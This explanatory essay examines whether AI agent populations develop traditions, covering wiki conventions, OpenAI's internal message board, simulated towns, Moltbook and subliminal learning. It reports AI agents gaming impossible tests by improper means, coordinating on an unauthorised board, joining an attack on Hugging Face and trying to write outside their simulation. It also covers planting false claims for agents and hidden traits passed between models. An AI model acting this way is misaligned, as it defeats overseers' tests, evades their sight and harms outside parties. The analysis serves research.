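Suppose the baseline rates are 0.25 for "CONFIRMED" and 0.03 for "confirmed", both invented values. The long-run share of capitals is then 0.25/0.28, or 89%, whatever the share on the page at the start. For a coined name, both rates might be 0.01. The next table shows the average share of form A if each new group of agents reads only what the previous group wrote.

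| Baseline rates | At the start | After 1 group | After 5 groups | After 20 groups | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.03 | 100% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.25 and 0.03 | 0% | 25% | 72% | 89% | 89% |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |

Uniformity alone is weak evidence of a tradition. After twenty groups, "CONFIRMED" would appear on nearly every page, but agents that followed only the same habits and never read each other's notes would also write it 89% of the time. Copying labels in proportion to how often they appear doesn't change the long-run average that the model's habits alone would produce.

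With coined names, by contrast, a page would still mostly use the name it started with, whether "R4" or "#4", after twenty groups. The difference between the pages reflects who wrote first. If the baseline rates were exactly zero, the average share would never change. De Marzo and colleagues see a safety risk because anyone who writes on a page before the agents arrive could set the terms they use, or plant a false claim about the right answer, without access to the model.

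Older text slows this drift if agents can read the whole page. If a page starts with three examples of "confirmed" and the same invented rates of 0.25 and 0.03 apply, only about 41% of its examples will be in capitals on average by the time it has thirty. Agents typically stopped writing on a page within an hour or so of its first edit, so many pages would never have got near their long-run share of capitals. Chance differences in the first examples can therefore remain visible for a while, even in habits that come from the model itself.

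As expected, conventions on the wiki varied from page to page. Two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they were on the same page than if they were on different pages. A simulation based on the equation gave a gap of 15 points. The real pages therefore differed somewhat more than copying alone would produce, and differences in their tasks may explain the remaining variation.

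### Other reasons for pages to differ

Agents that wrote on the same page usually had the same task, which creates the same difficulty as homophily among whales. If one statistics website prints numbers with commas and another doesn't, agents copying from the first will write commas on their page, which will look like a local custom. The wording of a question might also lead agents to write "deadline" instead of "horizon". In either case, an agent would match its page better than it matched the feed, so the 72% figure does not rule out shared tasks as the explanation.

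Cases where an agent switched to the page's form look like better evidence, since the agent and probably its task stayed the same. But some of these agents may have used an unusual form by chance the first time and then gone back to the usual one. Coined names are the hardest to explain by the task, because they have less to do with any particular website. However, only two of the 17 conventions are coined names, and one of them, "R4", is an obvious abbreviation.

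The researchers started with 32 conventions and kept only those that had enough data and whose less common form made up at least 5% of uses. This is reasonable, because competition between two forms can't be studied when everyone uses the same one. But it also removes the habits that all the agents had in common, where shared training would have been easiest to see.

De Marzo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody logged what the agents read. They know what was on the page, but an agent could have added a line without reading the rest. An agent could also change its username, and several agents could use the same one. The researchers argue that renaming can only weaken the signs of copying, but it seems more likely to strengthen them. An agent that wrote "R4", changed its name, and wrote "R4" again on the same page would be repeating itself, but it would count as a newcomer that had copied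 the page.

It is unknown how often this happened, but agents tended to return to the same page. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) took pairs of edits made close together in time on one page and compared their real usernames with randomly shuffled ones. Both edits came from the same username more often than chance would predict. This doesn't contradict the evidence of copying, because agents can read each other's notes and still make several edits in a row.

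Murtuza's first attempt had given the opposite result. Before the test began, the program had discarded every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs seemed to show agents coordinating, and no shuffle could produce more. Communication also seemed rare at first, because a search for general words chosen in advance, such as "message" and "reply", found only 33 edits. After reading samples of the text, Murtuza searched for words the agents actually used, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer", and found 4,320 edits, almost a third of the total.

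### Agents that choose the same page without seeing each other

Shared training could also have brought agents to the same pages. Tan, Olhava and colleagues tested this in *More than Independent* (2026), using a simplified wiki with no feed, search function or list of pages. Copies of one model took a quiz with made-up answers, and each had only half the answers in its notes. The instructions forbade sharing. A copy could find another's answer only by typing the exact title of the page where the other had written it.

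Many copies chose the same title anyway. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 51% of titles repeated the question's wording. Across five models, copies got 17% of their missing answers from another copy's page when there were two copies, and 56% when there were 128. Tan and colleagues call the cause default salience, which is what stands out to a copy because of its weights and instructions, before it has seen anything another copy did.

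The other influence, called precedent, is the effect of seeing what others have written. Copies of Gemma 3 27B posted more answers after reading a longer page, and a separate experiment confirmed that the page was the cause. Copies of Qwen3-8B stopped using the wiki in the next round in 23 of 72 cases after reading a page containing only their own note, compared with none of 28 cases after reading a note from another copy.

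Assuming that each copy acted independently, the behaviour of two copies predicted that of groups of up to 16 fairly accurately. In groups of 32 or more, four of the five models usually shared more than predicted, apparently because precedent began to matter. In groups that mixed Qwen and Gemma, copies mostly chose the same titles as others of their own model. An observer would have seen two communities with different customs, but much of the difference existed before any copy had read anything.

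These models are much less capable than the agents on the German wikis, and a guessing game is harder than following a feed. But the experiment shows that agents can gather on a page without copying one another, and that reading a page can change what they do next. A similar experiment could settle much of the argument about wording. Researchers would show fresh copies of the model real pages from DSEWiki, replacing every "R4" with "#4" on half of the pages. The task and the rest of the page would be identical, so any difference in what the copies wrote would come from the page's form.

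Earlier agents may also have influenced later ones through training. Nobody has explained how the agents came to settle on this particular wiki. Willison suggests they may have been in training at the time, in which case reinforcement learning could have taught later agents where to look. The researchers who published the record were unsure whether the task was part of training or evaluation. De Marzo and colleagues assume that anything passed from one group of agents to the next had to go through the pages, but if OpenAI was updating the weights between groups, some of it may have passed through the weights instead.

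Other sites might offer a comparison. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, volunteers have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though most of the finds are small and many lack independent confirmation. The volunteers found these sites partly by searching for the odd names and repeated phrases from the German wiki. Similar phrases on those sites are therefore not evidence of a wider tradition, because sites where agents used different phrases would have been harder to find.

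### The July message board

Agents at OpenAI also communicated on an unauthorised message board in the company's internal systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines its use between 8 and 13 July 2026, during tests of the agents' ability to exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of the agents later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

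The agents developed a shared vocabulary for managing their work, including HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner". In *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), Baronchelli, who also worked on the naming games, regards these terms as conventions that helped the agents organise the attack once it was under way but did not cause it.

It is less clear that agents learned the terms from one another. In the message-board experiment with hidden functions, an agent running on a Google model also asked its peers to "HOLD" their queries, with the same capitals, though it had presumably never seen OpenAI's board. Agents that need others to wait may therefore use HOLD quite often without copying it, and a more unusual shared term would be better evidence of learning.

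"Poisoned" is one such term. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They believed the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its answer, and called such a scorer "causal". They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the answer by improper means, because they expected the scorer to disqualify it. Their belief about the scorer was wrong, but hundreds of agents organised their work around it.

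A shared mistake is usually good evidence of copying, because there are many ways to be wrong. The evidence is weaker if both parties used the same source, such as two students whose textbook contains the error. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' belief came from their reading of the public ExploitGym paper, which describes the test. Several agents could have read it and reached the same conclusion separately.

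The belief also passed between agents directly. About ten hours after the board began, the agent that started it told a newcomer that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL". The newcomer became the board's main coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work traceable to it. Many agents may therefore have acted on the mistaken belief because another agent gave them work based on it. To find out how many learned the belief from the board, investigators could check whether each agent's reasoning mentioned a causal scorer before or after it first opened the board, and whether it had read the paper by then.

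### A board that came back

OpenAI traces an earlier board to May, when an agent in training left a note asking for a missing file and other agents began to leave similar notes. That board became unavailable when the system hosting it failed on 4 July, and OpenAI took the system offline the next day. On 8 July agents started a new board, using a different method of leaving messages.

This resembles the replacement experiments with guppies, in which a habit outlasted the fish that started it. But the guppies overlapped, so newcomers could watch earlier fish. For the practice to have passed from the first board to the second in the same way, some agent or text must have remained after the shutdown. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe one that did.

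Training may also link the two boards. The agents that started the second board ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first board existed. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally used improvised channels during training and that training had reinforced this behaviour. It believes this probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the later agents. It also thinks the behaviour first arose because the company trains its models to work together through an official tool. If so, the later agents may have inherited a readiness to leave notes but not the customs of the first board.

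The agents may also have reinvented the board, as apes may reinvent nut-cracking. In the experiment with hidden functions, no agent tried to communicate when it found an empty folder, which suggests that agents rarely start boards. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and one agent is enough to start a board. If each of 20,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of starting one, there would be an 86% chance that at least one did.

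Inheritance and reinvention are hard to separate here because training can change how likely an agent is to invent something. OpenAI could compare versions of the model saved before and after the first board existed, and count how often fresh copies of each start a board. A large increase would show that the later training contributed, but to show that the first board was responsible, OpenAI would also need to train a version without the episodes in which agents used it. Investigators could also check whether unusual terms from the first board reappeared on the second. Agents left messages differently on the new board, which is weak evidence against exact inheritance, though OpenAI had also blocked parts of the old system.

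### "Civilization" and its critics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described these events as the rise and fall of three AI "civilizations", and compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes him as saying that over a thousand agents formed hierarchies, agreed on ways to coordinate and pursued shared goals, and that some knowingly risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Patel says he would call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and argues that the behaviour makes no sense without concepts such as intention and collaboration.

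In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke defends this kind of language, arguing that treating AI models as human-like is a good way to predict what they will do, since developers train them on human writing and then give them a personality. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) attributes the appeal of Patel's account to how easy it is to understand.

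Many of the critics are mainly concerned with who gets the blame. The economist Christian Catalini told Patel to stop anthropomorphizing, saying the real problem is that AI companies have strong incentives to put speed before security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that anthropomorphic language distracts from OpenAI's lax safeguards and could lead people to think the agents are conscious and deserve legal rights. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, also thinks talk of a civilization distracts from human failures at OpenAI.

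These objections do not rule out that the agents learned from one another. A term or a false belief can pass from one agent to the next even if OpenAI is entirely responsible for what happened and the agents have no conscious experience. But calling the group a civilization is not evidence that they did learn from one another. Agents with the same weights and the same problem can develop hierarchies and shared goals in a single afternoon, whereas a tradition requires later agents to learn a practice from earlier ones.

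An AI-assisted essay in the newsletter Contraptions accepts that the agents planned and, to some extent, organised themselves, but finds no evidence that they invented their own goals. It argues that both the agents and their human observers inferred too much from real evidence. The agents imagined an elaborate scorer after reading a paper about scoring, and Patel imagined an empire after seeing that notes outlasted their writers.

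Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the text because there was far too much for people to read. They warned that these analysts often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so the selected examples may make the board look more impressive or better coordinated than it was. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had used the board.

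## Names coined in simulated towns and on a social network

OpenAI's agents could each have thought of a word like HOLD without reading it anywhere. A newly coined expression is better evidence that agents learned from one another if an agent working alone would be unlikely to come up with it. In September 2026, the New York company Emergence reported that small populations of AI agents had coined many such expressions without being asked to.

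Emergence ran eight simulated towns in parallel for 16 days, with ten agents in each. Seven towns each ran on a single model and the eighth ran on a mixture, according to Fernández de Lis's *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (2026). All eight had the same rules. The agents could visit more than 34 locations, use more than 120 tools and read real news, and the weather matched New York's. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) adds that the agents had roles and lasting memories, earned and spent a local currency, voted, and could amend a constitution. The town running on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

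### From a warning to a stock phrase

According to SmarterArticles, an agent running on a Mistral model finished a piece of work and warned its colleagues that "the ledger remembers", meaning that the town recorded what they did and would consult the record later. Another agent understood the phrase and passed it on. Baronchelli describes how "cold hands", a term for independent reviewers in one of the towns, spread in a similar way. One agent introduced the term, and others adopted it and soon used it without explaining it.

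Unexplained use is stronger evidence of social transmission for "cold hands" than for "the ledger remembers". An agent that has never seen "cold hands" would struggle to guess that it refers to reviewers, so agents that use it correctly have probably seen an explanation or worked out the meaning from earlier messages. Almost anyone could guess roughly what "the ledger remembers" means.

Fernández de Lis reports nearly 5,000 uses of the ledger phrase, and SmarterArticles reports more than 5,000. These totals mostly measure repetition. To reach 5,000, ten agents would have to average about 31 uses each per day for 16 days, and at most nine of them can have learned the phrase from the first agent to use it. An agent that keeps notes can also pick up its own earlier wording. The order in which the ten agents first used the phrase, and what each had read by then, would be better evidence of learning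 than the total.

The phrase may also be fairly easy to invent. A town with a currency gives agents a reason to think about ledgers, and a record that never forgets is a familiar metaphor. Language models may also tend to produce the word "ledger". In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave 19 models ten naming tasks over 505 runs, and nine of the models converged on names like "Ledgerly". The number of projects called Ledgerly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, rose from 10 to 803 in 2026.

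Some programmers may have copied the name from one another, but the GitHub numbers could also reflect AIs suggesting it to them separately. Schipper had earlier noticed the same pattern with Glyphfall, the name of his own word game. GitHub had no project called Glyphfall before 2026 and had fifteen by November. He spoke to two developers who had also used the name, and both told him that an AI had come up with it, so they could have arrived at it without hearing of each other's games.

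### One town for each model

Each town had its own favourite expressions. The reports give these meanings and counts:

| Town's model | Expression | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | "the ledger remembers" | Past actions will count against you | About 5,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | "clean null" | A verified absence, which is itself evidence | 863 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | "name-first" | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
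| Mixed | "cold read" | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

The towns had the same rules and tools, so shared circumstances do not easily explain why "clean null" caught on in one and "name-first" in another. But the towns ran on different models, and Emergence ran each town only once, as Baronchelli points out, so we can't tell whether "clean null" comes from GPT-5.5 or from something that happened in that town. The chimpanzee surveys had the same problem with customs that occurred in only one subspecies.

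A single run leaves the question almost completely open. If an expression appears in the only run, the chance of its appearing in a repeat could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. A chance of 100% would mean that ten copies of GPT-5.5 always come up with the expression in such a town, while 5% would mean that it was mostly an accident of local history, as one would expect of a tradition. Running the GPT town another nine times would be expensive but would do much to answer the question.

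A town whose agents run on different models allows a version of cross-fostering. If agents on several models start using "cold read" only after reading it, shared training cannot explain why they use it. If only agents running on the same model as its coiner use it, training is a more likely explanation, as it was for the Qwen and Gemma copies that chose different page titles in Tan and colleagues' wiki experiment.

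The total of 1,472 uses does not distinguish between these outcomes, because it combines all the models. "Cold read" is also a weak test case, because actors already use it for reading a script aloud without preparation, and engineers call an independent check a "cold eyes review". Both phrases presumably appear in the training data of models from different developers.

The towns also differed in how much of the conversation people could follow. The share of messages that Emergence's researchers could not understand peaked at nearly 55% in the Gemini town, about 50% in the GPT town, over 40% in the Claude town and 20% in the DeepSeek town. It stayed below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the entire experiment. One such message read "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted". Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, compared the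 transcripts to *Finnegans Wake*.

However, obscurity is a poor measure of whether agents have learned from one another. If SmarterArticles is right that the ledger phrase came from the Mistral town, the most heavily used expression arose in one of the two most readable towns. An agent could also become cryptic on its own by abbreviating its notes more each day. Baronchelli explains that some messages had become compressed, while others relied on shared metaphors or used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything. He also rejects the more dramatic headlines, since nobody has shown that the agents invented an entirely new language or deliberately hid what they were saying.

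### Two and a half million messages

A much larger study, *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price, Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026), followed in December. It tracked newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds (simpler simulations on a grid) and Moltbook. The towns appear to be Emergence's, since "clean null" is one of the names in the study. Eighty of the agents would then be townspeople, and most of the rest are presumably Moltbook accounts.

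To study how a name spreads, researchers have to establish where it began. This is fairly easy in a closed simulation with complete transcripts, where the first agent to write a name is usually its coiner. On Moltbook, the first account to write a name may have taken it from a web page or from its owner's instructions. If five accounts independently take a name from the same web page, the record will look as though the first account coined it and the other four learned it from that account.

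In all three settings, agents coined many names but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt names they had more exposure to, and adoption peaked near the agent that coined the name. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names did better. All of this is what one would expect if agents pick up names by reading them, but each finding could also have another cause.

Independent invention can make a few names common while most stay rare, because some names may be much easier to invent than others. Suppose ten agents in a town coin 1,000 names. Nobody else would ever think of 990 of them, but the other ten are so obvious that each agent has an 80% chance of using each one unprompted. About seven of the obvious names would then reach at least eight of the ten agents without any learning. An observer would see many names arise and very few catch on, and could wrongly conclude that the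 few had spread by learning. The baseline rate of independent invention therefore has to be measured for each successful name rather than averaged over all names.

The advantage of short names might have the same cause. A short name is quicker to write and perhaps easier to remember, but it is also easier to think of. Two agents are far more likely to come up with "Watchtower" independently than "the Watchtower of Second Thoughts".

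The peak near the coiner resembles the pattern that researchers look for in network-based diffusion analysis, and it has the same weakness as evidence, because neighbours tend to have the same surroundings. Two agents beside a broken bridge both need a name for it, and may each arrive at "Broken Bridge" independently, but their shared surroundings would not explain why both called it "Old Complaint". To separate learning from shared surroundings, researchers need names that the thing does not suggest, or two names that suit it equally well, such as the "R4" and "#4" that De Marzo and colleagues compared on the German wikis.

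### When a name becomes a tool

The names that spread across a town within hours mostly referred to tools and proposals. In the towns described in *Neuralese in plain English* (Baronchelli, 2026), agents could write new tools and put them to a vote. A tool that won approval became available to everyone in the town under its own name. The agents built 50 such tools, 29 of which were each used by at least eight of the ten agents in a town.

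This counts as social learning if the term includes learning from others' products, but it is weak evidence that agents copy one another's language. Once an agent has registered a tool, the town's software requires other agents to use the name that agent gave it whenever they use the tool. It would be stronger evidence if agents kept using the name in conversation, when a description would do just as well.

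Agents in one town used "clean null" for a claim that they had properly tested and found to have no effect. One of them then built a grading tool with CLEAN_NULL as a possible result, so any agent that graded something with it could see the term without reading another agent's message. Baronchelli gives a similar example from the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July. RESETWATCH began as a word in one agent's message and became the name of another agent's system for logging resets. An analysis that counted only messages as exposure would miss exposure through tools like these and might mistake later uses for independent invention.

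A shared event can also lead agents to coin many new names. When agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of naming followed. They had a new problem and new things to talk about, so many of them might have begun coining names at once even if none had been reading the others' messages. The burst alone does not show whether they settled on the same names.

### Six objects with nothing to describe

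The follow-up experiments address several of these problems together. In the first, as Baronchelli describes it, groups of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen gave the objects names like "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. Since nothing about an object makes "red" more suitable than "green", an agent cannot work out the right label from the object itself.

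The researchers then ran 20 new populations. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63% of the time. This is about the rate expected if eight of the ten agents agreed on a word and the other two each used a word of their own. Agents from different populations matched 16% of the time.

When two populations have never met, the first object in one has no particular connection with the first object in the other. The researchers therefore paired objects across populations in whatever way produced the most agreement. If two populations had both used the words red, green and blue, but for their objects in a different order, this pairing would have counted them as agreeing. The populations must therefore have differed in the words they used, not just in which object got which word.

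The comparison between populations is the study's best evidence against shared training as the explanation. In Emergence's towns, a difference in vocabulary could always have come from a difference between models. If the 20 populations ran on the same model, they had identical weights, instructions and objects, so something that happened within each population must have made its words differ from the others'. Training still had a good deal of influence, since it is presumably why agents used colour words at all, but it did not determine which words a population ended up with.

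Chance differences in the agents' first choices could produce this result only if agents also responded to one another. If each agent picked its labels at random and kept them, two agents from the same population would match no more often than two from different populations. The gap between 63% and 16% is therefore evidence of learning, and much cleaner evidence than any number of repetitions of the phrase "the ledger remembers".

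The result may not hold for larger populations. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) proposes that a shared regularity should count as a norm only if, among other things, repeated runs can produce different outcomes. Large groups playing the naming game can fail this criterion. For example, a thousand Qwen agents might always end up with the same six words. Featureless objects would also suit a replacement experiment, since a newcomer could not work out the local word on its own.

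### Who is writing on Moltbook?

Names can be tracked for longer on Moltbook than in a 16-day simulation. The site opened in January, and Baronchelli reports that about half of the names widely adopted in its first two weeks reappeared in April or later. By contrast, when agents chose usernames on the German wiki, names that had scrolled out of the latest thirty had little effect on their choices.

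Reappearance is a rather weak test, though, because a single later use could be enough. That use might come from the original account reading its own notes, or from an agent that came up with the name independently. If names survive because new accounts learn them from old ones, accounts that have read a name should be more likely to use it than equally active accounts that have not.

A person may also have put them there. By Li's timing measure, more than half of the accounts with enough posts to analyse looked human-influenced. A person can create a false tradition without impersonating an agent. Suppose one person owns thirty accounts that follow one another and adds "the kettle is on" to every account's instructions. The accounts become active at different times over the next few hours, so the phrase appears in one account after another.

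To an outsider, the resulting record would look very much like social learning, even though no agent had learned the phrase from another. Twenty-nine of the thirty accounts would have had a chance to read the phrase before using it. Because the accounts follow one another, adoption would peak near the apparent coiner. The phrase would persist until the owner changed the instructions, and any new account the owner set up in the same way would use it too.

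Li's method would probably miss this, because these thirty accounts would post at perfectly regular intervals. To detect standing instructions, researchers can treat the thirty accounts as a single case, if the site's records show who owns each account, and check whether accounts with other owners took up the phrase. They can also see what happens when the owner changes the instructions. If all thirty accounts drop the phrase at once while still reading old messages that contain it, they probably never copied it from those messages.

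Timing is still useful as a filter. Li classed about 1,500 accounts as autonomous, which is plenty for a study of whether names spread among them. These accounts are not independent of people, because they read posts by all the other accounts, but they do not need to be. People trained the first great tits at Wytham, and the birds' habit became a tradition because other birds then learned it from one another. Similarly, a person could coin a name in one Moltbook post, and it could become a tradition if agents picked it up there and passed it on. Human involvement is a problem when a person keeps supplying the behaviour to agents that seem to be learning it.

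Emergence's towns are easier to interpret in this respect. Nobody running the towns asked agents for new expressions or rewarded them for producing any, and no private owner could add a phrase to one agent's instructions. The agents could read news written by people, but the same news was available in every town.

### A year on Chirper.ai

On Chirper.ai, an older social network for AI agents, human direction is at least partly recorded. A person gives each agent a "backstory", a text averaging 192 tokens that sets its personality. The agent then chooses for itself whether to post, reply, search the web, or follow and unfollow other agents. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by about 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024.

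They converted each agent's posts into a list of 384 numbers representing their content, then measured how similar the lists were. Agents in the same community, as defined by who followed whom, were on average 1.22 times as similar as agents from different communities. Some of this similarity existed before the agents followed each other. When choosing whom to follow, agents were 1.91 times as likely to pick a similar agent. Homophily is thus clearly present among AI agents, as expected when agents find each other by searching for topics.

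To find out whether agents also influence each other, Hashemi and Macy examined how similar connected agents were after different lengths of time. The similarity was about six times as high after a year. The same growth appeared among 4,805 agents that had no backstory, and agents with backstories posted less and less in line with them over time. Both findings are evidence against the explanation that agents with similar backstories grew more alike by gradually expressing their given personalities more fully.

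These results fit social influence but do not establish it. The agents could look up trending posts, so two connected agents might grow alike because both followed the trends. If Chirper.ai switched its agents to a newer language model during the year, they would all have changed together. An agent's own posts accumulate in its memory and could draw it away from its backstory even if nobody else were on the site. A useful control would be pairs of agents that joined at the same time and had equally similar interests but never read each other's posts. If those pairs converged as quickly as the connected pairs, the connections would not be the cause.

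Unfollowing could also raise the average similarity between connected agents, unless the same pairs are compared throughout. Suppose a tenth of new connections are between agents with a similarity of 0.6, and the rest are between agents with a similarity of 0.04. The average is just under 0.1. If all the dissimilar pairs disconnect within a year, the average for the remaining pairs will be 0.6, about six times as high, even though no agent has changed the way it writes.

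The same process could give a whole community a distinctive vocabulary. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study of how communities of AI agents develop distinct linguistic identities, favours attraction as the explanation. If agents join communities that already write as they do, a community can keep its vocabulary for months as members come and go, even if no newcomer learns a word. A vocabulary that survives turnover is then not reliable evidence of a tradition. Researchers would have to compare each newcomer's vocabulary before and after it joined, or assign newcomers to communities at random, which is simple in a simulated town but hardly possible on a public network.

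## Traits that pass from one model generation to the next

Developers replace their models every few months, and a habit can outlast the model that started it. Suppose the company with the kettle agents replaces their model with its successor, and agents on the new model also write "the kettle is on". The successor may have learned the phrase from the old model, or both models may have learned it from the same human writing.

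### Three routes and the records they leave

Traits pass most directly when developers train the new model on the old one's outputs. Conmy (2026) uses this method in *Open distillation of hereditary traits* to study how habits pass from a teacher model to its student. One of the teachers is Google's Gemma 3 27B, which expresses negative emotion unusually often. To trace such a habit, an investigator needs the training examples and labels showing which model wrote each one.

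Even that record can be incomplete, because an earlier model can influence a later one without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained only on its own outputs, which a second model scored. The judge's hidden trait could reach the student through the scores alone, so investigators also need the scores, the judge's name and its instructions. The goblin references in OpenAI's models started in a similar way. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, its reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favour outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same task.

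Developers can also train on an earlier model's text by accident, because so much of it is on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for AI detectors' errors. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share is growing by about eight percentage points a year. It is highest on the least connected sites, at 27.5%, and lowest on the most central ones, at 11.6%. These are shares of pages, so the share in a developer's training data could be quite different after filtering.

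Researchers can use Common Crawl's dated snapshots to find when a phrase first appeared on the web and how common it was before developers trained a given model. The snapshots don't record whether the developers trained the model on those pages, and few AI-written pages name the model that wrote them.

The third route is through the context. If the company leaves the old agents' notes and memory files in place, agents on the new model will read them when they start. The history of each file and a log of which agents opened it would help trace this route. Starting a copy of the new model without the files would also show whether the phrase comes from the notes or the weights.

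### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through text that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the study in 2026. Their main experiment had five steps:

1. Give a teacher model an instruction such as "You love owls."
2. Ask it to continue short lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might add 654, 823 and 571.
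3. Discard any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining answers, starting from the same base model as the teacher and leaving out the instruction.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal much more than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning instead of numbers, and when Cloud's team gave the teacher its preference through fine-tuning instead of instructions.

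Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Before training, 8.9% of its answers named a wolf. After training on numbers from a teacher instructed to love wolves, the share rose to as much as 50.4% when the student was given Qwen's default instruction in both training and testing.

Training on any list of numbers might change a model's preferences among animals, so researchers also need a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) included one in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. As well as examining the students' answers, they measured how closely the change in each student's internal activity matched the change that the instruction had caused in the teacher. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the control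 stayed at about 0.1, while the match in the other students rose steadily during training.

This is stronger evidence of transmission than anything from the German wikis or Moltbook. The teacher and student have the same base model, but the researchers chose the teacher's preference, so shared training can't explain why one student comes to prefer owls and another cats. Aplin's team similarly chose which great tit populations got males trained to push left.

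### Why numbers can carry it

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot make the student worse on the objective the teacher was trained on. This holds whatever the outputs are about.

A network with two weights shows why. Suppose that training a teacher to prefer owls moved its weights by (3, 1), in some very small unit, and that one output in the number task rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and by 2 for each unit of the second. The teacher's output has then risen by 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. Training the student to match this output moves each of its weights in proportion to that weight's effect on the output, so they move by (5, 10) before scaling down.

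The student has moved in the teacher's direction if multiplying their two moves weight by weight and adding the results gives a positive number. Here the sum is 3 × 5 + 1 × 10 = 25, so the student has moved somewhat towards preferring owls. If *d* is the teacher's move and *g* lists the effect of each weight on the output, the gap is *g*·*d* and the student moves by (*g*·*d*)*g*. The sum is therefore always (*g*·*d*)², the square of the gap, which is never negative.

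This argument fails if the student has a different base model. Suppose its output rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and falls by 4 for each unit increase in the second. Closing the same gap of 5 now moves its weights by (5, −20), and the overlap is 3 × 5 − 1 × 20 = −5. With real models the comparison makes even less sense, because the weights of two separately trained models don't correspond to each other.

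The theorem allows the student not to move at all, and it covers only one very small training step, whereas real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. It also applies to teachers whose weights have changed, but in most of the experiments the teacher only has an instruction in its context.

Researchers can push a model towards some behaviour by adding a steering vector, which is a fixed list of values, to its internal activity. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal works much like adding one such vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers the teacher generates. When they cancelled the vector in the teacher but kept the instruction, the effect on the student nearly disappeared. For four animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector did not change an untrained model's preferences, and students did not learn to prefer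 those animals from the teacher's numbers either.

### When teacher and student have different bases

Cloud's team mostly failed to pass preferences between models built on different base models. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent the same concept. For example, the vectors they took from OLMo, an open model, made OLMo worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had produced.

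The limit is not absolute, since Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, got preferences to pass between different base models through numbers, though only weakly. In phantom transfer, a related method, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any answer that mentions the thing it was told to like, such as the United Kingdom. Preferences also pass between different models this way, but follow-up studies found that the answers still contained subtle clues, which people and AI judges could often spot. The student may therefore have learned from the meaning of the text in the usual way.

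*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes subliminal learning as most consistent when both models derive from the same model. If a habit passes easily between unrelated models, an investigator therefore has reason to search the text again for clues that the filter missed.

### An artifact of one training method?

Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. Nief and colleagues found that preferences passed most strongly at intermediate ranks and not at all when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile artifact of LoRA.

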